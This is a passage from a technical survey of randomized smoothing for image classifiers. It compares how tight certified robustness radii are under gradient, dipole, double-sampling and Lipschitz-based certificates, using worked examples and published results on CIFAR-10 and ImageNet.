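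| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 28.5 | 1.163 | 6.82 | 5.86 | 5.80 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 194.8 | 1.163 | 17.89 | 15.38 | 15.36 |

When all the wrong votes lie in one direction, as with a half-space, a step that way quickly increases their number. With the ball, f gives the wrong label when the noise vector is unusually long, whatever its direction, and adding a short step hardly changes that length. In 3,072 dimensions, the original label still has 98.8 per cent of the votes at a distance of 1.163, where the certificate guarantees only half.

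The ratio is larger for less secure inputs, and is 17.6 at p = 0.6 in 3,072 dimensions. Curvature could therefore contribute, alongside sampling, to the similar trend Cullen and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10.

No attack could reduce the ratio of 5.86, because the label changes at distance 6.82 in every direction. Attacks on real networks achieve much lower ratios, such as Cullen and colleagues' median gap ratio of 1.56 over the CIFAR-10 images their attack flipped. Since any successful attack gives an upper bound on r*/R, the boundary of g around most of those images must be much closer to a half-space than to a ball.

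### The valid pixel range

The certificate covers every perturbation of length below R, including those that make a pixel darker than black, which an attacker who needs a valid image cannot use. In the ball example this restriction makes no difference, because there is always a valid direction as good as any other. In other cases the limit on pixel values alone can produce a large gap between the certified radius and the attack distance.

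Take a half-space again, where R = r*. The shortest perturbation is parallel to the normal vector w of the boundary, but some pixels may already be at the limit in the direction they would have to move. Let s be the share of ‖w‖² that belongs to these blocked pixels. If no other pixel reaches its limit, the shortest valid perturbation leaves the blocked pixels alone and has length

R / √(1 − s).

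Suppose four fifths of the pixels are black, as in a typical handwritten digit, and moving along w would darken half of these black pixels. With equal weights, s = 0.4, so the perturbation must be 29 per cent longer. In the running example, its length grows from 1.163 to 1.50, even though the theorem is exact.

The factor can be infinite. Suppose f depends on a single pixel, whose value is 0.9, and changes its label only when that value exceeds 1.2. Then R and r* are both 0.3, but no valid image changes the label because pixel values cannot exceed 1.

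To measure this factor, one can run the attack with and without the pixel limits and confirm both label flips on fresh noise. The unrestricted perturbation gives the better upper bound on r*, while the restricted one is what an attacker could actually submit. An attack that works poorly near the limits can exaggerate the difference, so both runs need equally careful tuning.

### Adding the gradient

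A certificate can rule out some of the worst cases if it uses information about f beyond p. The second-order certificate of Levine and colleagues also uses the gradient of p, but gains little from it. In the ball example, where the gradient is zero, using it raises the certified radius only from 1.163 to 1.288. The true radius is 6.82 or 17.89, depending on the dimension, so nearly all of the gap remains.

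Estimating the gradient also takes many votes. Levine and colleagues need only an upper bound on the gradient's length, so they don't estimate the whole vector. They draw pairs of independent noise vectors, multiply the dot product of each pair by the two votes, and average the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of σ⁴‖∇p‖², but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, they did not improve the certificates significantly until they used 10 million samples per image.

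Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently derived the same Euclidean certificate. They calculate that estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. Their estimator of the gradient's length needs a number of samples that grows only with √d. They tested it on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, using 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. They describe the gain in Euclidean radius as marginal.

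The gradient helps more with the shape of the certified region than with its radius. If moving along ∇p gains votes for the label, the certified region extends far in that direction. It is shortest in the opposite direction, which sets the radius. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore obtained much larger improvements for perturbations restricted to one colour channel, which usually cannot point directly against the gradient.

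They also prove that using more derivatives would eventually close the gap. With Gaussian noise, p equals its Taylor series around x at every input. Someone who knew all the derivatives at x would therefore know p everywhere, and with two labels could calculate r* exactly. In practice, even the first derivative takes a lot of computation to estimate from noisy votes.

Levine and colleagues found a way to use the positions of the wrong votes with less computation, which they call dipole smoothing. For each noise vector ε, they run f on both x + ε and x − ε. These copies lie on opposite sides of x, so if both get the wrong label, no single perturbation can move towards both. The certificate uses the probability that both copies keep the label and the probability that only x + ε does. Its radius equals the ordinary radius for a half-space, and for the ball it equals the 1.288 that a zero gradient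 gives.

Dipole smoothing does not depend explicitly on d. In the ball example, 100,000 runs of f would certify a radius of about 1.26, compared with 1.145 for CERTIFY. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Levine and colleagues report modest improvements, mainly with a million samples and for images with small radii. The certificate sometimes shrank for images with large radii, typically by less than 1 per cent, because 100,000 runs provide only 50,000 independent pairs and the method must bound two probabilities.

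### Votes under a second noise distribution

Li and colleagues' double sampling adds votes from a second noise distribution Q. The smoothed classifier still uses the original noise, so its labels and r* stay the same. The certified radius is the largest within which the smoothed label is guaranteed not to change, for every base classifier that matches both observed vote probabilities.

In the ball example, let Q be the original Gaussian restricted to noise vectors short enough to stay inside the ball. Every copy drawn from Q keeps its label, so all the wrong votes must come from outside the ball. Exactly 1 per cent of the original noise falls outside, the same as the share of wrong votes, so f must be wrong everywhere outside the ball. This determines f completely, and the certified radius becomes 6.82 or 17.89, equal to r*. Li and colleagues prove more generally that for any base classifier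 with two labels, some single extra distribution makes the certificate exact. Finding that distribution requires knowing the decision region of f, which nobody knows for a neural network.

Sampling removes most of this gain. Suppose the 100,000 votes and α = 0.001 are both split equally between the two distributions. After 50,000 unanimous votes under Q, up to 0.015 per cent of the noisy copies drawn from Q could still get the wrong label. In the worst case, these copies all lie on one side of x, and a small perturbation in that direction reaches them. The certified radius is then about 1.8 in both 3,072 and 150,528 dimensions, which is better than 1.145 but no longer grows with dimension. Certifying a radius of 3 on CIFAR-10 would take roughly ten billion samples from Q.

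Li and colleagues smooth with generalised Gaussian noise, whose length varies much more than that of ordinary Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, the squared length typically varies by 50 per cent for their noise, compared with 0.4 per cent for ordinary Gaussian noise. A perturbation has to add a comparable share to the squared length before it changes the vote, so r* can grow with √d. They prove that, if f makes no mistakes on the shorter noise vectors, double sampling with known probabilities certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d in sufficiently high dimension. With σ = 0.5 and ImageNet's dimension, this is 3.9. They also prove that no certificate can grow this fast with ordinary Gaussian noise. For example, the ball's r* grows only with the fourth root of d.

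The main experiments used 1,000 test images per data set and 100,000 votes in total for each method. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for networks with ordinary noise training. The last column gives the gain as a distance at equal accuracy, estimated by interpolating between the published radii.

| Data set | Ordinary certificate | Double sampling | Increase in radius |
|---|---|---|---|
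| MNIST | 25.5% | 34.1% | about 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 6.4% | about 9% |
| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% | about 19% |

These gains require no change to the classifier and are larger than those from gradients at this number of votes. They would lower a gap ratio of 2 to between 1.7 and 1.9. However, the comparison applies to generalised Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods certifies as many images or slightly more, even without double sampling.

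### Probing the boundary with many noises

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any number of extra distributions. They compare the certificate from a single noise distribution with a perfect certificate, which uses complete knowledge of f. They measure the gap as the difference between the vote probabilities that the two certificates guarantee after an attack, so it does not convert directly into a ratio of distances.

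For noise distributed uniformly in a ball and a cone-shaped decision region, the difference grows as the cone gets narrower. In the extreme case, it approaches 1 as the dimension increases, so the single-noise certificate guarantees nothing even though the label is safe. Like the Gaussian ball, this example shows only what can happen and doesn't establish what is typical.

Ettedgui and colleagues proved that if the vote probability does not fall when the noise gets slightly wider, the single-noise certificate at that point cannot be optimal. On CIFAR-10, the estimated probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when the noise radius increased by 0.05, a sign that their certificates are loose.

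This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test counts any rise, however small. If the two probabilities were practically equal, sampling error would make about half of the estimates rise. A rise does not show how much radius the certificate loses. The test can also miss very loose certificates. In the ball example, wider noise lowers the vote probability even though R is far below r*.

With enough extra noise distributions, the certificate comes as close to the perfect one as desired. The proof covers the input space with a grid of small cubes and samples each cube separately, which recovers the shape of the decision region, but the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge of the region's shape sharply reduces the number of distributions needed. If the region is known to be a cone with its tip at a given point, two distributions are enough to find its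 angle.

Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement the method for real networks. The hardest part is finding the worst base classifier that matches all the observed probabilities, which takes a computationally intensive optimisation with noisy integrals. For Gaussian probes, they reduce these integrals from d dimensions to two, but the optimisation is still needed.

### Limiting the slope of the base classifier

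Delattre and colleagues narrow the worst case by assuming that the base classifier cannot change abruptly. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving the input a distance t changes its value by at most Lt. Votes jump between 0 and 1, so no finite L applies to them. Delattre and colleagues therefore smooth the network's scores instead of votes, and their certificate applies to the label with the highest average score, which may not be the one with the most votes.

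The ordinary worst case is a half-space, where the score jumps from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. With a Lipschitz constant of L, the steepest possible replacement is a ramp, on which the score falls at slope L over a distance of 1/L. Write p for the average score and Φσ for the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The paper shows that the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) at a point is at most

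K = L [ Φσ(s + 1/L) − Φσ(s) ] / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where s, the position of the ramp, is the solution of

p = 1 − L ∫ Φσ(u) du, with u running from s to s + 1/L.

As L grows, the ramp approaches a jump and K approaches 1/σ, so the one-sided radius Φ⁻¹(p)/K approaches the ordinary radius σΦ⁻¹(p). For finite L, K is smaller, so the one-sided radius is larger than the ordinary one. With several labels, the paper divides each of the two terms in the general formula by its own slope limit. A full guarantee uses the largest K within some neighbourhood of x.

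The gain depends on how wide the ramp is relative to the noise. The paper illustrates the new radius with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, which makes the ramp about twice as wide as σ. For two labels, the new radius is then 11 per cent larger at p = 0.99 and 18 per cent larger near an even vote. At σ = 0.5 and the same L, it is only about 1 per cent larger near an even vote.

The main experiment used LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, on CIFAR-10. Delattre and colleagues trained it with noise of σ = 0.5 but smoothed it with σ = 0.12. They plotted the ordinary certified accuracy, the accuracy that the new radius would certify, and the accuracy under projected gradient descent with 40 steps of length 0.2. The curve for the new radius lies closer to the attack curve than the ordinary certified curve does, and they conclude that ignoring the Lipschitz property explains part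 of the gap.

They also estimated L for several networks by searching for the steepest change within 0.15 of an input. The table shows the largest increase in radius near an even vote, calculated from the formula and some of these estimates.

| Network | Noise in training | Estimated L | Noise in smoothing | Increase in radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.12 | 13% |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
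| ResNet-110 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.12 | 0.4% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.3% |

The combination in the main experiment is therefore unusually favourable. At the usual noise levels, the Lipschitz property explains almost none of a gap ratio of 1.5 or 2 for ResNet-110, the network type used in many of the CIFAR-10 measurements.

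Delattre and colleagues evaluated K only at x itself, and they call the new curve an approximation instead of a guarantee. With two labels this simplification seems harmless, because the limit on the slope is largest at x and falls as the vote approaches a tie. The estimate of L is a more serious problem. A search for the steepest change can miss it, so the true L may be larger. The theorem also requires L to hold wherever the noise lands, but they searched only within a radius of 0.15, and noise with σ = 0.12 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 6.7.

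Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid L. For LiResNet this product is 6, which would still give a sound increase of up to 8 per cent at σ = 0.12. For ResNet-110 it lies between about 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹², which makes the certificate practically the same as the ordinary one.

Delattre and colleagues say that they should ideally have attacked the smoothed classifier directly, and that the reported accuracy under attack is probably slightly too high. Part of the distance between the attack curve and the certified curve therefore comes from using a weaker attack.

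A limit on slope also does not constrain curvature. If the ball in the earlier example had a soft edge with L = 4, r* on CIFAR-10 would still be about 6.8, while the new radius would rise only from 1.163 to about 1.17.

### Changing the classifier instead

All these certificates can tighten R without changing the smoothed classifier, so r* and any attack distance already found remain valid. Other methods increase the certified radius by training the network differently or changing the noise, but this produces a new g with a new r*, so both the certification and the attack have to be repeated. If retraining doubles both R and r*, the classifier is more robust but the gap ratio is unchanged.

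Changing the classifier often increases certified accuracy more than tightening the certificate. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a training method that encourages consistent predictions under noise raised the ordinary certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 4.1 to 13.8 per cent. Double sampling without retraining raised it from 4.1 to 6.4 per cent, and only this second increase is evidence that the original certificate was loose.

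*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level σ with the input. One smoothed model sets σ and certifies a distance within which σ stays the same. A second model classifies the input using that σ and certifies a distance within which the label stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two distances. Within the first distance, the second model is an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise, so the slope argument for h applies to it. An attack has to target both stages, since it may succeed by changing σ instead of the votes.

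The 2026 proposals mostly address other parts of the problem. Park and colleagues and Lin and colleagues estimate the vote probabilities with less computation but keep the same formula for the radius, so the worst-case factor remains. Dhar and colleagues change the network's architecture, so their method also needs a new attack. For an unchanged classifier with ordinary Gaussian noise, the gradient certificate, the dipole certificate and double sampling still seem to be the main practical ways to show that part of the gap comes from the worst-case factor.
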